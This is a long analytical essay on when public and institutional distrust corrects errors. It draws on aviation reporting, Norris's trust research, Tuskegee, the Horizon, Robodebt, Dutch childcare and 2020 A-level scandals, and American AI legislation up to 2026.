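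The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) responded by setting up the Aviation Safety Reporting System in 1976. Pilots, controllers and others use it to report mistakes and near misses in confidence. The FAA pays for the system, but NASA runs it, because pilots were unlikely to confess to the agency that could suspend their licences. NASA removes the names and looks for hazards that other crews should know about. The FAA generally waives the penalty for an accidental violation if the person reports it within ten days, but not for crimes or accidents.

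The National Transportation Safety Board investigates crashes. It is independent of the FAA, so it can blame the regulator as well as the airline. It can't make rules, but the government has to answer its recommendations within 90 days. People suing for damages can't use the board's report on the cause as evidence, which gives those involved less reason to hide things from investigators.

The reporting system gives people with doubts a way to get problems corrected. A pilot who notices a confusing instruction can tell someone who can warn everyone else, and passengers benefit without having to suspect anything. Nobody knows how many lives the system has saved, because engines, training and radar improved over the same years. We also can't tell from the reports how common a mistake is, since people choose what to report.

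The safeguards also depend on regulators staying suspicious. The FAA let Boeing's own employees do much of the certification work on the 737 MAX, and Boeing left new flight-control software out of the pilots' manuals. That software contributed to a crash in October 2018. An FAA analysis then estimated that, without a fix, the aircraft might have about 15 more fatal crashes over the fleet's lifetime, but the agency let it keep flying while Boeing worked on one. A second crash followed in March 2019, bringing the total killed to 346.

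### Whether trust follows performance

If people judge institutions well, they should trust good governments more than bad ones. The political scientist Pippa Norris's *In Praise of Skepticism* (2022) sorts people's judgments into four kinds, according to whether they trust an institution and whether it is trustworthy. Trusting a good institution and mistrusting a bad one are both accurate, and Norris calls them sceptical. She calls trust in a bad institution credulous and mistrust of a good one cynical.

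Norris regards credulity and cynicism as equally mistaken because both ignore how an institution has performed. Credulous people may keep a corrupt government in office or, in an example from Norris's *The two faces of trust*, drink bleach as a cure for Covid-19. Cynical people may reject sound advice from a competent health service.

*Trust in Government Redux* (Norris, 2022), a working paper drawn from the book, uses surveys from about 80 societies between 2017 and 2021 to score how far people trusted their government, parliament, parties and civil service. It compares these scores with experts' ratings of how well each country was governed, and classes countries as open or closed by how free people were to speak and to find alternative sources of information.

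| Experts' rating of the country | Correlation with trust, 43 open societies | Correlation with trust, 35 closed societies |
|---|---|---|
| Overall quality of governance | 0.56 | −0.15 |
| Control of corruption | 0.58 | −0.01 |
| Effectiveness of government | 0.59 | 0.05 |
| Liberal democracy | 0.37 | −0.64 |

In open societies, people trusted well-governed states more. In closed societies, trust had no detectable relationship with the quality of governance, and people expressed more trust the less democratic their country was.

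Norris found that people in ten closed societies, much like people elsewhere, trusted institutions more if they thought them competent, impartial and honest, with competence mattering most. Norris thinks propaganda and censorship kept them from knowing whether their rulers had those qualities. But some of their apparent credulity probably came from fear of answering honestly. In other research, Norris found that support for leaders in repressive countries looked considerably higher when interviewers asked directly than when they used a method that hid each person's answer.

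Free speech alone may not be enough for people to judge their governments accurately. Among the 31 open societies with better-educated populations, the correlation between trust and overall governance was 0.78. Among the nine with less schooling, it was −0.95, meaning trust was higher where governance was worse. Norris takes these results as evidence that education helps people judge accurately. But that theory explains only why a lack of education would weaken the correlation, not why it would reverse it. Nine countries are also too few to settle the matter.

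The method also can't show whether trust is at the right level, because a correlation measures only how closely trust follows differences in quality. Suppose four governments deserve scores of 20, 40, 60 and 80 out of 100, and their citizens give them 50, 60, 70 and 80. The correlation is perfect, but the worst government gets two and a half times the trust it deserves. To call a whole country cynical or credulous, a researcher must also decide how much trust a given rating deserves. The division into open and closed countries is also crude. Norris split them at the average, which put Brazil and Mexico in the same group as China.

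### Critical trust

Poortinga and Pidgeon (2003), in *Exploring the Dimensionality of Trust in Risk Regulation*, describe an attitude that doesn't quite fit any of Norris's types. They studied British attitudes to the government's handling of climate change, radioactive waste, genetically modified (GM) food, genetic testing and radiation from mobile phones. For all five, the answers formed two separate dimensions. One was general trust in the government's competence, care, fairness and openness. The other was scepticism about how it made policy.

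"Critical trust" combines high trust with high scepticism. Someone with this attitude relies on a regulator but doesn't accept everything it says. Poortinga and Pidgeon think a society may often work better with critical but involved citizens than with fully trusting ones.

Taylor-Gooby's *Social Divisions of Trust* reports that in a survey of 1,536 people in Britain, general trust was below the midpoint of the scale for all five risks studied. Scepticism, measured by statements that government distorts facts in its favour, is too influenced by industry and changes policy without good reason, was relatively high. Ipsos' *Trust In The Government Low* reports that only about a third of people trusted the government even a little to tell the truth about climate change or radioactive waste.

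Taylor-Gooby also examined a 2003 survey of 1,363 people about GM food. More sceptical people trusted the government less if they were middle-class or graduates, but slightly more if they were working-class or less educated. Taylor-Gooby suggests that people with little influence may doubt the government and still feel they have no choice but to trust it. One participant in a related study said "we have to trust the scientists".

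This resignation could look the same as critical trust on a questionnaire, but it protects nobody, because people don't act on their doubts. Someone can be both trusting and sceptical and still have no way to act on the scepticism. In the survey of attitudes to science that Taylor-Gooby cites, some 70% of people thought the government didn't listen to the results of public consultations.

Taylor-Gooby's best example of useful scepticism comes from the sociologist Brian Wynne's study of sheep farmers in Cumbria, in north-west England, after the Chernobyl disaster. Government scientists wrongly predicted how the radioactive contamination would develop, at great cost to the farmers. They also made basic mistakes in their experiments because they didn't understand sheep behaviour or the local land. The farmers understood both, so they could point to particular errors.

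Public suspicion of GM food was less specific. When the British government held a national debate on GM crops in 2003, most of the response was hostile, and many participants mistrusted the government. An official evaluation concluded that the debate had probably overstated the opposition, and critics pointed out that such events attract people with strong opinions. By 2005, the government did not expect anyone to grow GM crops commercially in Britain soon. The suspicion was effective, but it held back the whole technology, even though a scientific review had found no case for ruling out all GM crops and had recommended judging each one separately.

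### Health and earned distrust

Distrust can do the most harm when an institution has earned it but also provides something people need. From 1932 to 1972, researchers from the US Public Health Service observed 399 black men with syphilis in and around Tuskegee, Alabama, to see how the disease progressed without treatment. Claudio (2007), in *Environmental Justice*, points out that an effective treatment was available. The researchers didn't tell the men what they were doing. The public found out in 1972.

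Alsan and Wanamaker (2016), in *Tuskegee and the Health of Black Men*, asked whether the 1972 news about the Tuskegee study harmed black men who had never been in it. They compared older black men with other groups, before and after 1972, at different distances from the study's victims. Suppose that after 1972 the death rate among older black men rose by 5 per 1,000 near Tuskegee and by 2 far away, while among white men it rose by 1 nearby and not at all far away. The gap between near and far grew by 3 for black men and by 1 for white men, so the estimated effect of the news is the difference, 2 deaths per 1,000.

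Using this method, they found that older black men mistrusted doctors more after the disclosure, saw them less often and died sooner. They estimated that life expectancy at age 45 fell by up to 1.5 years for black men, about 35% of the 1980 gap between black and white men. An early draft, *Tuskegee and the Health of Black Men* (Alsan and Wanamaker, 2016), reported that the disclosure seemed to affect women and veterans less. Both groups had more experience of medical care, which may have given them other evidence for judging doctors.

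The paper appeared in the *Quarterly Journal of Economics* in 2018, and its main finding, the 1.5-year estimate, is now disputed. *The Tuskegee Syphilis Experiment*, a critique in *Econ Journal Watch*, re-examined the data and found no credible evidence that the disclosure raised black men's death rate. Its author objects to both the theory and the statistical methods, but accepts that the experiment could plausibly have made black people mistrust doctors. The 2018 paper's method removes changes that affected everyone near Tuskegee, or black men everywhere, but its estimate could still reflect a separate change that happened to affect older black men near Tuskegee at about the same time.

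Mistrust doesn't always change what people do. The survey Claudio describes tested whether memories of Tuskegee kept black Americans out of medical research. It found that black Americans were more afraid than white Americans of being used as guinea pigs but about equally willing to take part.

In July 2011, Pakistanis learned that the CIA had used a vaccination campaign as cover in its search for Osama bin Laden. The Taliban then used the news in propaganda against vaccines and the people who gave them. Monica Martinez-Bravo and Andreas Stegmann studied the consequences in *In Vaccines We Trust?* (2022). They compared children who were due for vaccination before the news with children who were due after it. They did this across districts with different levels of support for Islamist parties, because they expected people to be more receptive to the propaganda where support was higher.

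Vaccination rates fell by 12–20% for each standard deviation of support for these parties. In a district where 70% of children would otherwise have had a vaccine, a fall of that size means 8 to 14 more children in every hundred went without it. The estimate doesn't separate the effect of the news from that of the propaganda. It also measures only the difference between districts, so it would miss any fall that was the same everywhere.

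People in both countries had good grounds for their distrust. Government doctors had let black men go untreated, and a spy agency had used a vaccination campaign as cover. But the treatments still worked, and the harm from avoiding them fell mostly on the people who distrusted the institutions or their children, rather than on the officials who had caused the distrust.

Two measures for addressing distrust start by changing the institution. Alsan, Wanamaker and Hardeman (2020), in *The Tuskegee Study of Untreated Syphilis*, think that recruiting a more diverse group of doctors may be the most promising way to raise minority patients' trust. In 2014, the White House said the CIA would no longer use vaccination programmes as cover. Telling people to be more trusting would have been a poor remedy, because it would have meant asking them to ignore true information.

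### Why distrustful people want more regulation

Distrust also affects what people want from government. In *Regulation and Distrust* (2010), the economists Philippe Aghion, Yann Algan, Pierre Cahuc and Andrei Shleifer found that governments regulate business more in countries where people trust each other less, and that people in these countries want more government intervention even though they know their government is corrupt.

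Their model explains why this can make sense. In the model, some people learn to be considerate towards strangers and others don't. Inconsiderate people harm the public if they go into business, for example by polluting, and take bribes if they become officials. Regulation prevents some of the harm but gives corrupt officials more opportunities to take bribes.

Suppose an inconsiderate firm does harm worth 10, which regulation prevents. Regulation costs each firm 1 in paperwork, plus a bribe of 4 if the official is corrupt. Suppose also that officials are as likely to be corrupt as firms are to be inconsiderate. In a country where a tenth of people are inconsiderate, regulation prevents harm worth 1 per firm and costs 1.4, so people are better off without it. In a country where half are inconsiderate, it prevents harm worth 5 and costs 3. People there want regulation even though half their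 officials take bribes, because unregulated firms would do more harm than regulation costs.

Heavy regulation makes considerate behaviour less rewarding because officials obstruct decent firms along with the rest, so fewer people learn to behave considerately. A country can therefore settle into high trust with few rules, or into low trust with many rules and a lot of corruption.

The link between distrust and regulation may not mean that distrust causes regulation. Regulation may cause distrust, since paying bribes to get a licence could teach people to distrust each other. Poverty or a history of dictatorship could cause both. Aghion and colleagues accept that regulation reduces trust and include this in their model, but it makes it harder to tell how much distrust increases regulation. Their evidence on individuals helps because, among people living under the same country's rules, those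 who are more distrustful still tend to want more state control. But distrustful people may differ from their neighbours in other ways, such as having lost money to a dishonest employer.

If the theory is right, distrust of AI companies could lead people to demand rules even if they have little faith in regulators. Pew's figures on Americans, most of whom lack confidence in both, fit that pattern. In the model, however, distrustful countries get more regulation without getting officials who can be relied on to enforce it.

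### What carries over to AI

Laux makes the most detailed attempt to apply institutionalised distrust to AI, focusing mainly on the human overseers that the EU's AI Act requires. Some overseers can change a decision before it takes effect, like a doctor using a diagnostic tool, and others review decisions afterwards, like an auditor. Either kind may lack competence or have bad incentives, so Laux proposes six principles for designing their jobs.

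An institution that wants to use an AI system should first produce evidence that its overseers can do the work. It should publish how well they perform, and people affected by a decision should be able to appeal or complain. Auditors should rotate, so that they don't depend on pleasing one client. Groups should make some of the decisions, and no single oversight body should hold too much power.

Laux expects these principles to help with bad incentives but is less sure that they will make overseers more competent. Rotating auditors may even make them less competent by giving them less time to learn how a system works. This limitation is serious because democracies developed checks on power mainly to restrain people who might abuse it, while the overseers in laboratory experiments had no corrupt motive and still missed the machine's errors. The Act also requires two people to confirm a biometric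 match. Laux thinks it should require a third if the rule is meant to improve accuracy, because pooling only two judgments does not help much.

An ineffective overseer can also do harm. Laux cites research in which people initially trusted an AI system more when they heard that a human was involved. If that human can't catch errors, the safeguard leads people to trust the system more than they should.

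Keeping overseers competent may also be harder with AI than in older institutions. The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox* (2026) points out that people maintain their oversight skills through practice, and that AI now does the work that gave them that practice. An appeal judge stays in practice by deciding cases, but a radiologist who mostly approves a machine's readings may gradually get worse at reading scans unaided.

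Sean McGregor's *Preventing Repeated Real World AI Failures by Cataloging Incidents* (2021) presented the AI Incident Database, a public collection of harms and near misses modelled partly on aviation's databases. It relies heavily on news stories, whereas pilots report their own mistakes before anyone has died. A pilot who descends too early usually finds out and has a personal interest in preventing the next crash, but someone who believes a chatbot's invented reference doesn't know there is an error to report.

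Aviation also gives reason not to assume that humans should always be able to overrule machines. Laux describes how Airbus built aircraft whose automation can overrule the pilot to prevent human error, while Boeing let pilots override the automation. Which design is safer in a given situation depends on whether the pilot or the automation is more likely to be wrong.

Norris's results suggest that the public will judge AI companies accurately only if it can learn how they perform. Journalists in open societies can criticise an AI company freely, but the company usually holds the figures on how often its systems fail. People can't compare robotaxi operators, for example, while only Waymo publishes its mileage. In that respect, they are like citizens whose government controls the evidence about itself.

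The health studies apply least directly to AI. A person who avoids a chatbot gives up much less than one who avoids doctors, and may lose nothing if a search engine answers the question equally well. The closest parallel would be a hospital that used a biased AI system and concealed it. Patients who found out might avoid the hospital altogether, even for treatments that didn't involve AI.

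## Four computer systems whose errors the public disputed

People who distrust doctors after a scandal can avoid hospitals, but people can only dispute the result when a public body's computer records them as owing money or lowers their exam grade. In four well-documented disputes in Britain, Australia and the Netherlands, courts or ministers eventually accepted that the complainants had been right about the system. This took four days in one case and about nineteen years in another.

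Only one of these systems involved AI, and only in part. The Post Office's Horizon was ordinary accounting software, Australia's Robodebt scheme relied on a simple averaging rule, and England's exam regulator used a statistical formula. The Dutch tax authority used a model trained on past cases to choose which claims to investigate, but harsh repayment rules caused much of the harm. The disputes are still relevant to AI because the people affected had to challenge results without being able to inspect the systems that produced them.

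| System | What it was | First known doubts | Official correction | People harmed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Horizon, UK | Accounting software | 2000, subpostmasters | December 2019, High Court judgment | Over 900 wrongly prosecuted, and thousands more who lost money or work |
| Robodebt, Australia | Averaging rule | 2014, government lawyers; late 2016, the public | November 2019, Federal Court orders | About 433,000 with unlawful debts |
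| Childcare benefits, Netherlands | Strict repayment rules and a machine-learning risk model | 2014, parents and their lawyer | October 2019, change in case law | More than 40,000 parents |
| A-level grading, England | Statistical formula | April 2020, statisticians; 13 August, students | 17 August 2020, government reversal | About 280,000 grades lowered, not all of them wrongly |

### Horizon

In 1999, the Post Office began installing Horizon, a computer system supplied by Fujitsu. Self-employed subpostmasters ran most of its branches, and if Horizon showed that a branch should have had more cash than it did, the Post Office made the subpostmaster cover the shortfall. The Post Office could also prosecute subpostmasters itself, so the organisation that claimed to have lost the money decided whether to bring charges.

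Alan Bates, who ran a branch in north Wales, disputed Horizon's figures in 2000 after tracing most of a £6,000 shortfall to duplicated entries. The Post Office ended his contract in 2003. Other subpostmasters rang the helpline, and many remember staff telling them that nobody else was having such trouble.

Subpostmasters could see that their cash didn't match Horizon's total, but they usually couldn't find out why. Fujitsu kept the records of known errors, and its engineers could alter a branch's accounts without the subpostmaster knowing.

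A system can be right nearly all the time and still produce many false accusations. Suppose 12,000 branches balance their accounts every week, and the software creates a false shortfall once in every 10,000 balances. That makes about 62 false shortfalls a year. If theft causes another 62, half of all shortfalls are false, although the software is right 99.99% of the time. A court that is told only the 99.99% figure will be far too confident that the defendant is a thief.

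The same figures help explain why the subpostmasters were isolated. One who knew 20 others had only about a one in ten chance of knowing anyone with a false shortfall that year. The Post Office received complaints from all over the country, so it could have noticed the pattern long before the subpostmasters did.

Challenging the Post Office alone was also ruinous. Lee Castleton, a subpostmaster in Bridlington, disputed a debt of about £26,000 in court without a lawyer. He lost in 2007 and had to pay £321,000 in legal costs on top of the debt. With those sums at stake, fighting a false debt would cost less on average than paying it only if the chance of winning were better than 92%.

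Computer Weekly first reported the scandal in 2009, according to Solicitors Journal's *Reimagining access to justice in a digital age*. Subpostmasters formed a campaign group the same year. Eventually 555 of them sued together, which gave them the money to hire experts and the legal power to obtain Fujitsu's error records. The case began in 2018, and the judge ruled on Horizon's reliability in December 2019. Computer Weekly credits the case with proving that Horizon had caused phantom losses. Lord Beamish, who campaigned for the subpostmasters, has said the Post Office spent over £100 million of public money on its defence, according to Parallel Parliament's *Victims and Courts Bill Debate* (2026).

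The judgment didn't automatically overturn any convictions. Courts had overturned fewer than 100 by January 2024, when a television drama about Bates made the scandal a national issue. Parliament quashed most of the rest that May.

Legal Cheek's *Legal presumption in spotlight* reports over 900 wrongful prosecutions. Asian Voice's *Post Office scandal* (2025) reports around 1,000 wrongful convictions. It also says that the Post Office suspended or dismissed thousands more people and that the scandal may be linked to at least 13 suicides.

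### The presumption that computers work

Under English law, prosecutors once had to show that a computer was working properly before they could rely on its records. In 1997 the Law Commission, which advises on law reform, recommended abolishing that rule. The change came in 2000, just as Horizon was reaching Post Office branches. Courts have since presumed that a computer was working correctly unless there is evidence that it wasn't, as the Ministry of Justice's *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025) explains.

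A defendant can rebut the presumption by showing that the software may have been faulty, and the prosecution then has to prove that it was working. But the defendant needs some evidence of a fault, and in the Horizon cases the opposing organisations held that evidence. Solicitors Journal lists further barriers, including cost and the limited technical knowledge of lawyers and judges.

The presumption does save courts from holding a technical inquiry into every printout. The computer scientist Harold Thimbleby accepts this in *Law reform driven by understanding computers*, although he considers the presumption naive. The presumption also wasn't the only cause of the wrongful convictions. Prosecutors must disclose evidence that could help the defence, and the Court of Appeal quashed 39 convictions in 2021 largely because the Post Office had failed to do so. Under the old rule, a Post Office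 willing to withhold evidence might have produced a witness to say that Horizon worked.

Peers have repeatedly tried to change the law. An opposition peer who supported one attempt in April 2024 had become a minister by that December, when Lord Arbuthnot teased her about it (Parallel Parliament, 2024). The Ministry of Justice asked for evidence in January 2025. It wanted any reform to cover material that software generates, including AI output, but not material that a device only records, such as text messages. It put breathalyser readings in the second group, but a breathalyser calculates its result, so the two groups may be hard to separate.

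Baroness Levitt, the justice minister handling the Victims and Courts Bill, accepted in February 2026 that the presumption could be an "enormous obstacle for defendants". But she feared that abolishing it could bring the criminal courts to a standstill, because they rely every day on emails, medical records and driving-licence printouts (Parallel Parliament's *All 5 Baroness Levitt contributions to the Victims and Courts Bill 2024-26*). She saw a stronger case for reform where a conviction rests solely or mainly on computer evidence.

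Baroness Chakrabarti redrafted her amendment to meet that objection. The new version would have abolished the presumption but let courts admit computer evidence that nobody challenged or could reasonably challenge. Courts could have admitted other computer evidence only if they were reasonably satisfied that it was reliable. Lord Arbuthnot pointed out that France, Germany and India have stricter rules and that their criminal courts still function. Parallel Parliament records that Chakrabarti withdrew the amendment on 10 March 2026 because the government preferred to change the rules of court. The bill became law on 29 April, according to Westminster Brief's *Victims and Courts Act 2026*.

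Two days later, the committee that writes those rules approved a draft for ministers to discuss with the peers. The minutes of the Criminal Procedure Rule Committee's *Meeting on Friday 1st May, 2026* (2026) show that members worried about the "potentially severe consequences" of having to prove in every case that a computer worked. Their draft was much narrower than Chakrabarti's amendment. It was meant to make lawyers comply with existing conditions in the Criminal Justice Act 2003, one of which requires proof that any information people fed into a machine was accurate. That condition wouldn't expose a fault in the machine itself, and the same section expressly preserves the presumption that a mechanical device was properly set.

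*The Criminal Procedure (Amendment) (No. 2) Rules 2026* (2026), the next set of rules from the Criminal Procedure Rule Committee, took effect on 5 October without even that modest change. The presumption therefore remains part of English law in late 2026, and rules of court may not be able to remove it. At its June meeting, the committee agreed that its rules couldn't determine whether expert evidence is admissible, because that is a matter for the common law. The presumption is also a common-law rule.

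### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme looked for people who had been overpaid welfare. Benefits depended on what a person earned each fortnight, but the tax office's records often showed only a yearly total. The scheme divided that total by 26 and treated the result as the person's income in every fortnight.

Suppose someone earned A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then lost their job and correctly reported no income while on benefits. Their income averages A$1,000 a fortnight over the year, so the scheme would treat them as having earned that much in each fortnight they were unemployed and might demand their benefits back. The error was built into the method, since averaging gives wrong fortnightly figures for anyone whose income varies.

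The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, which reported in July 2023, found that government lawyers had advised against the scheme in 2014, before it began. Officials went ahead without the change in the law they had been told they needed. Welfare staff had previously investigated discrepancies in recipients' reported income themselves, but Robodebt required recipients to disprove the debt, sometimes with payslips several years old.

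The public noticed the errors soon after the scheme expanded in 2016. Recipients knew which weeks they had worked, and by January 2017 they were comparing letters online under the hashtag #NotMyDebt. Journalists explained the averaging error. Ministers answered that the system was working. The Royal Commission found that the minister then responsible had abused his power by using recipients' personal information in the media to discourage criticism.

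People could appeal to a tribunal, and from March 2017 some tribunal members ruled that averaging couldn't prove a debt. But these decisions weren't published, and the department didn't appeal against them or apply them to anyone else. When Madeleine Masterton challenged a debt in the Federal Court in 2019, the department recalculated it as zero, which left the judge with little to decide. An appeal system can therefore help the people who use it without fixing the fault for anyone else.

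Deanna Amato brought a second test case, which ended in November 2019 when the government agreed to court orders that her debt was unlawful. The government had stopped relying on averaging alone a few days earlier. By then, the scheme had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.7 billion from about 433,000 people and collected roughly A$750 million of it. The Royal Commission called it "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal".

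### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

The Dutch tax authority paid childcare benefit in advance and later checked whether parents were entitled to it. If parents couldn't document some small part of their own contribution, it often demanded the whole year's benefit back. A parent who had received €9,000 and couldn't account for €300 might have to repay all €9,000.

From 2013, the authority also used a model that scored claims for the risk of error or fraud. Amnesty International's 2021 report *Xenophobic Machines* describes it as a self-learning algorithm whose inputs included whether the applicant was a Dutch citizen. Officials who reviewed the high-scoring claims weren't told what had produced the score. The Dutch data protection regulator found that the authority's use of nationality was discriminatory. But the model wasn't the only cause of the scandal. In the best-known case, human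 investigators on a fraud team stopped the benefits of hundreds of parents because they used the same childminding agency.

These parents had an advantage over the subpostmasters, since many of them shared an agency and, from 2014, a lawyer, Eva González Pérez. They could see that officials were rejecting their documents without saying what was missing, but not why officials suspected them. Some who later asked for their files received pages almost entirely blacked out.

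In March 2017, one of the tax authority's legal advisers wrote that it had acted wrongly and should compensate the parents. The National Ombudsman recommended compensation that August. Neither could compel the authority to pay. The Council of State, the country's highest administrative court, could have done so, but it upheld the all-or-nothing repayment rule until October 2019. In 2021, it admitted that it had upheld the rule for too long.

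Meanwhile, journalists at *Trouw* and RTL Nieuws and two members of parliament, Pieter Omtzigt and Renske Leijten, continued to pursue the case. A parliamentary inquiry titled its December 2020 report *Unprecedented Injustice*, and the government resigned the following month. More than 40,000 parents have now been officially recognised as victims.

### The 2020 exam results

When the pandemic closed schools in 2020, England's exam regulator, Ofqual, asked teachers to predict each student's grade and rank the students in each subject. For most classes, Ofqual's formula then largely ignored the predictions. It calculated a set of grades from the school's results in earlier years, adjusted them for the current students' previous attainment, and assigned them in rank order. An outstanding student at a school where nobody had recently earned a top grade was therefore unlikely to get one.

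Experts had doubts months before the results came out. In April, the Royal Statistical Society offered Ofqual two advisers, who declined to sign a confidentiality agreement that they feared would stop them criticising the formula. In July, the House of Commons Education Committee asked Ofqual to publish the formula, but Ofqual waited until results day to do so, and the formula was still used.

On 13 August, students learned that 39% of A-level grades were lower than their teachers had predicted. They could compare results with friends within minutes and check them against their mock exam marks. They needed any dispute settled within days because universities were filling places.

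The education secretary ruled out a reversal two days later. On 17 August, after street protests and threats of legal action, students were allowed to keep the higher of the formula's grade and their teachers' prediction.

The government could act this fast because the exam boards already had the predictions. But the predictions were generous. The share of A-level grades at A or A* rose from about 25% in 2019 to about 38%, so some students must have received higher grades than they would have earned in an exam. The protesters were right that the formula treated many individuals unfairly, but the predictions that replaced it also had errors, and hardly anyone who benefited from those would report them.

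### What turned complaints into corrections

The people who complained had private knowledge of the right answer, which most users of AI lack. Bates knew where the money had gone, and welfare recipients knew when they had worked. They didn't need to understand the software to know that it was wrong about them. But other people can't see this knowledge. A dishonest subpostmaster would also have blamed Horizon, so officials could learn little from one denial.

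Many similar complaints from people who don't know each other are much better evidence than a single complaint, but someone has to collect them. The exam students could do that in a morning, while the subpostmasters needed most of a decade. Although Robodebt's victims found each other within months and the Dutch parents shared a lawyer, both groups waited years because officials denied the fault and the people who agreed with the victims couldn't order a change.

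Access to the system's records mattered most when the error was hard to reproduce. Anyone with a calculator could check Robodebt's averaging, but nobody could prove what Horizon had done to a branch's accounts without Fujitsu's records. Journalists helped in every case by finding more victims and making it politically harder to do nothing, but they couldn't force Fujitsu to hand over its records, as a court could.

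In all three slow cases, the individual also had to disprove the official claim. In its response to the Ministry of Justice, the research project Probable Futures said prosecutors and software developers should have to prove that a system is reliable. This would help most where errors are silent, because usually only the company that runs the system can look for them. It would be less useful to a benefits claimant who can't get a hearing.

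Political influence probably also explains some of the difference in speed. The exam results upset families in every constituency at once. Welfare recipients and immigrant parents had less influence over ministers, and accusations of fraud made other people less willing to believe them.

A dispute over Capture, the accounting program that some branches used before Horizon, suggests that these obstacles remain even after a famous scandal. Capture ran from floppy disks on separate computers. The Post Office first told campaigners it had no information about the program. Parallel Parliament reports that by March 2026 the Post Office was opposing the first appeal, which was brought on behalf of a woman who has died. Flinders (2026), in *Post Office Capture appeal objections not 'right, just or fair'*, reported in June that an influential group had told the Post Office there was a "clear case"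 that the Capture convictions were unsafe. Everyone involved now knows that Post Office software can be wrong, but fewer than 30 people are seeking to clear their names, and the evidence is about thirty years old.

### Whose trust did the harm

In these cases, trust did the most damage when it came from people with power over others. Judges and juries accepted Horizon's figures, and the Dutch Council of State accepted the tax authority's reading of the law. They had less reason to be suspicious than the people accused, and they lost nothing when they were wrong. Sir Wyn Williams, chair of the public inquiry into Horizon, blames much of the suffering on "misplaced reliance" on the system's accuracy (*Sir Wyn's address after publishing Volume 1 of his final report*).

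But many officials can't simply have trusted the computers too much. Williams found that Post Office staff "knew or at the least should have known" that Horizon could make errors, according to Neighbourhood Retailer's *Official inquiry finds Post Office scandal had “disastrous impact on victims”*. Payne (2025) reports in *Post Office bosses ‘maintained fiction’ Horizon was accurate, inquiry concludes* that the bosses kept claiming the data was always accurate while they prosecuted people. Robodebt's officials had their lawyers' advice, and the Dutch authority had its adviser's memo. Automation bias may explain why a juror believed a printout, but not why officials carried on after being told of a fault. Training these officials to be more sceptical of computers would have achieved little, because they lacked a reason to admit the error.

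The wider public wasn't especially sceptical either. Neighbours shunned some subpostmasters as thieves. The useful distrust came from the people the systems were wrong about and owed little to general suspicion of computers.

### How often doubters are right

These four cases are famous because the doubters won, so they can't show how often people who dispute a computer's decision are right. Complaints that turn out to be baseless don't usually lead to inquiries. For every person like Bates, there may be ten who blame the software for their own mistakes, or there may be none.

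Appeal records don't settle the question either. Suppose 1,000 people receive a computer-generated debt, 100 appeal and 60 win. The error rate is 60% among those who appealed, but overall it could be from 6% to 96%, depending on how many of the other 900 owed the money and how many gave up. To find out, an agency would have to investigate a random sample of all its decisions, including ones nobody disputed.

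Even in hindsight, it may be unclear who was honest. When Parliament quashed the Horizon convictions in 2024, the government accepted that this would probably clear some people who had really stolen. It judged that, after so many years, reviewing each case would take too long and leave too many innocent people convicted.

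## What public distrust has produced in law and company policy

The victims of Horizon and Robodebt could each point to a wrong figure. Most people who distrust AI have no such specific error to dispute, but they can vote and press for rules, and Americans have done a good deal of both since 2025. To credit distrust of AI with an outcome, we need evidence that public opinion influenced the people who decided it, and that the public was objecting to AI's failures. In the American record, there is rarely good evidence of both for the same outcome.

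### The Senate vote on state AI laws

In 2025, the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from regulating AI for ten years. The moratorium was the top priority of large technology companies including Microsoft and Meta, according to Bloomberg Government's *Senate Votes 99-1 to Strip AI Provision From Trump’s Tax Bill* (2025), and White House advisers supported it. On 1 July, the Senate voted 99–1 to remove the moratorium from the bill.

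The Senate was less united than the margin suggests. Marsha Blackburn, a Republican opponent of the moratorium, had agreed to a compromise with its main advocate, Ted Cruz. Inside Privacy reports that the compromise would have shortened the moratorium from ten years to five and exempted certain state laws. The deal collapsed during an all-night session, and Blackburn joined Democrats in sponsoring the amendment that removed the moratorium. By then the moratorium had no chance of passing, and even Cruz voted to remove it.

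The Markup (2025) reported that Republican opponents argued the moratorium would endanger jobs, infringe on states' rights and let deepfakes spread. The arguments about jobs and deepfakes are worries about AI, but the states' rights argument would apply to almost any subject. Forty state attorneys general and 17 Republican governors also opposed the moratorium, which would have reduced their states' powers whatever voters thought of AI. Public worry may have made it easier for senators to side with these officials, but pressure from the officials is the better-documented cause.

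The vote left states free to pass AI laws but did not make any AI system safer. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes other ways the Trump administration then tried to discourage these laws. A December 2025 executive order set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and threatened some states' federal funding. In March 2026, the White House asked Congress to override "cumbersome" state laws. By June, states were increasingly regulating AI despite the president's warning, according to Associated Press' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026).

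The administration became more concerned about safety only after Anthropic restricted the release of its Mythos model in April 2026. Mythos could reportedly find thousands of software vulnerabilities by itself. The White House considered a formal government review of such models before release, but the order it issued in June made participation voluntary. That month it also used export controls to stop anyone but US citizens from using Mythos and a related model, Fable. Most Americans had been uneasy about AI for years by then, so the new capability explains the timing better than their unease does.

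In July, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act, which would require licensed outside evaluators to assess the leading companies' models for catastrophic risk. That summer, the Institute for Law & AI had called a draft federal bill the best attempt so far, but said Congress shouldn't pass it without stronger federal powers and narrower limits on state laws.

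### What the state safety laws require

In September 2024, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed SB 1047, the first major state bill on AI safety, which would have required developers to be able to shut a model down completely. He signed a lighter law, SB 53, a year later. New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 and amendments to it in March 2026, and Illinois followed with SB 315 in July. All three laws apply to "frontier" models, the largest and most capable ones.

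| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act, as amended | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takes effect | January 2026 | January 2027 | 2027 |
| Published safety framework | Required | Required | Required |
| Incident reports | Deadline depends on severity | Within 72 hours | Required |
| Whistleblower protection | Yes | No | Yes |
| Independent audit | Optional, but the developer must disclose whether it had one | Same as California | Required every year |

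Public worry probably helped these laws pass, but it explains little of their content. CSIS found that the strictest state proposals failed, while those closer to what companies already did became law. New York's legislators dropped a requirement for outside evaluation from the RAISE Act after fierce opposition. California's legislators added one to SB 53 in July 2025 and later removed it. Hochul objected that the original RAISE bill imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), and the amendments brought it into line with California's law. Americans didn't become noticeably less worried while legislators were removing these requirements, so industry objections more likely explain the removals.

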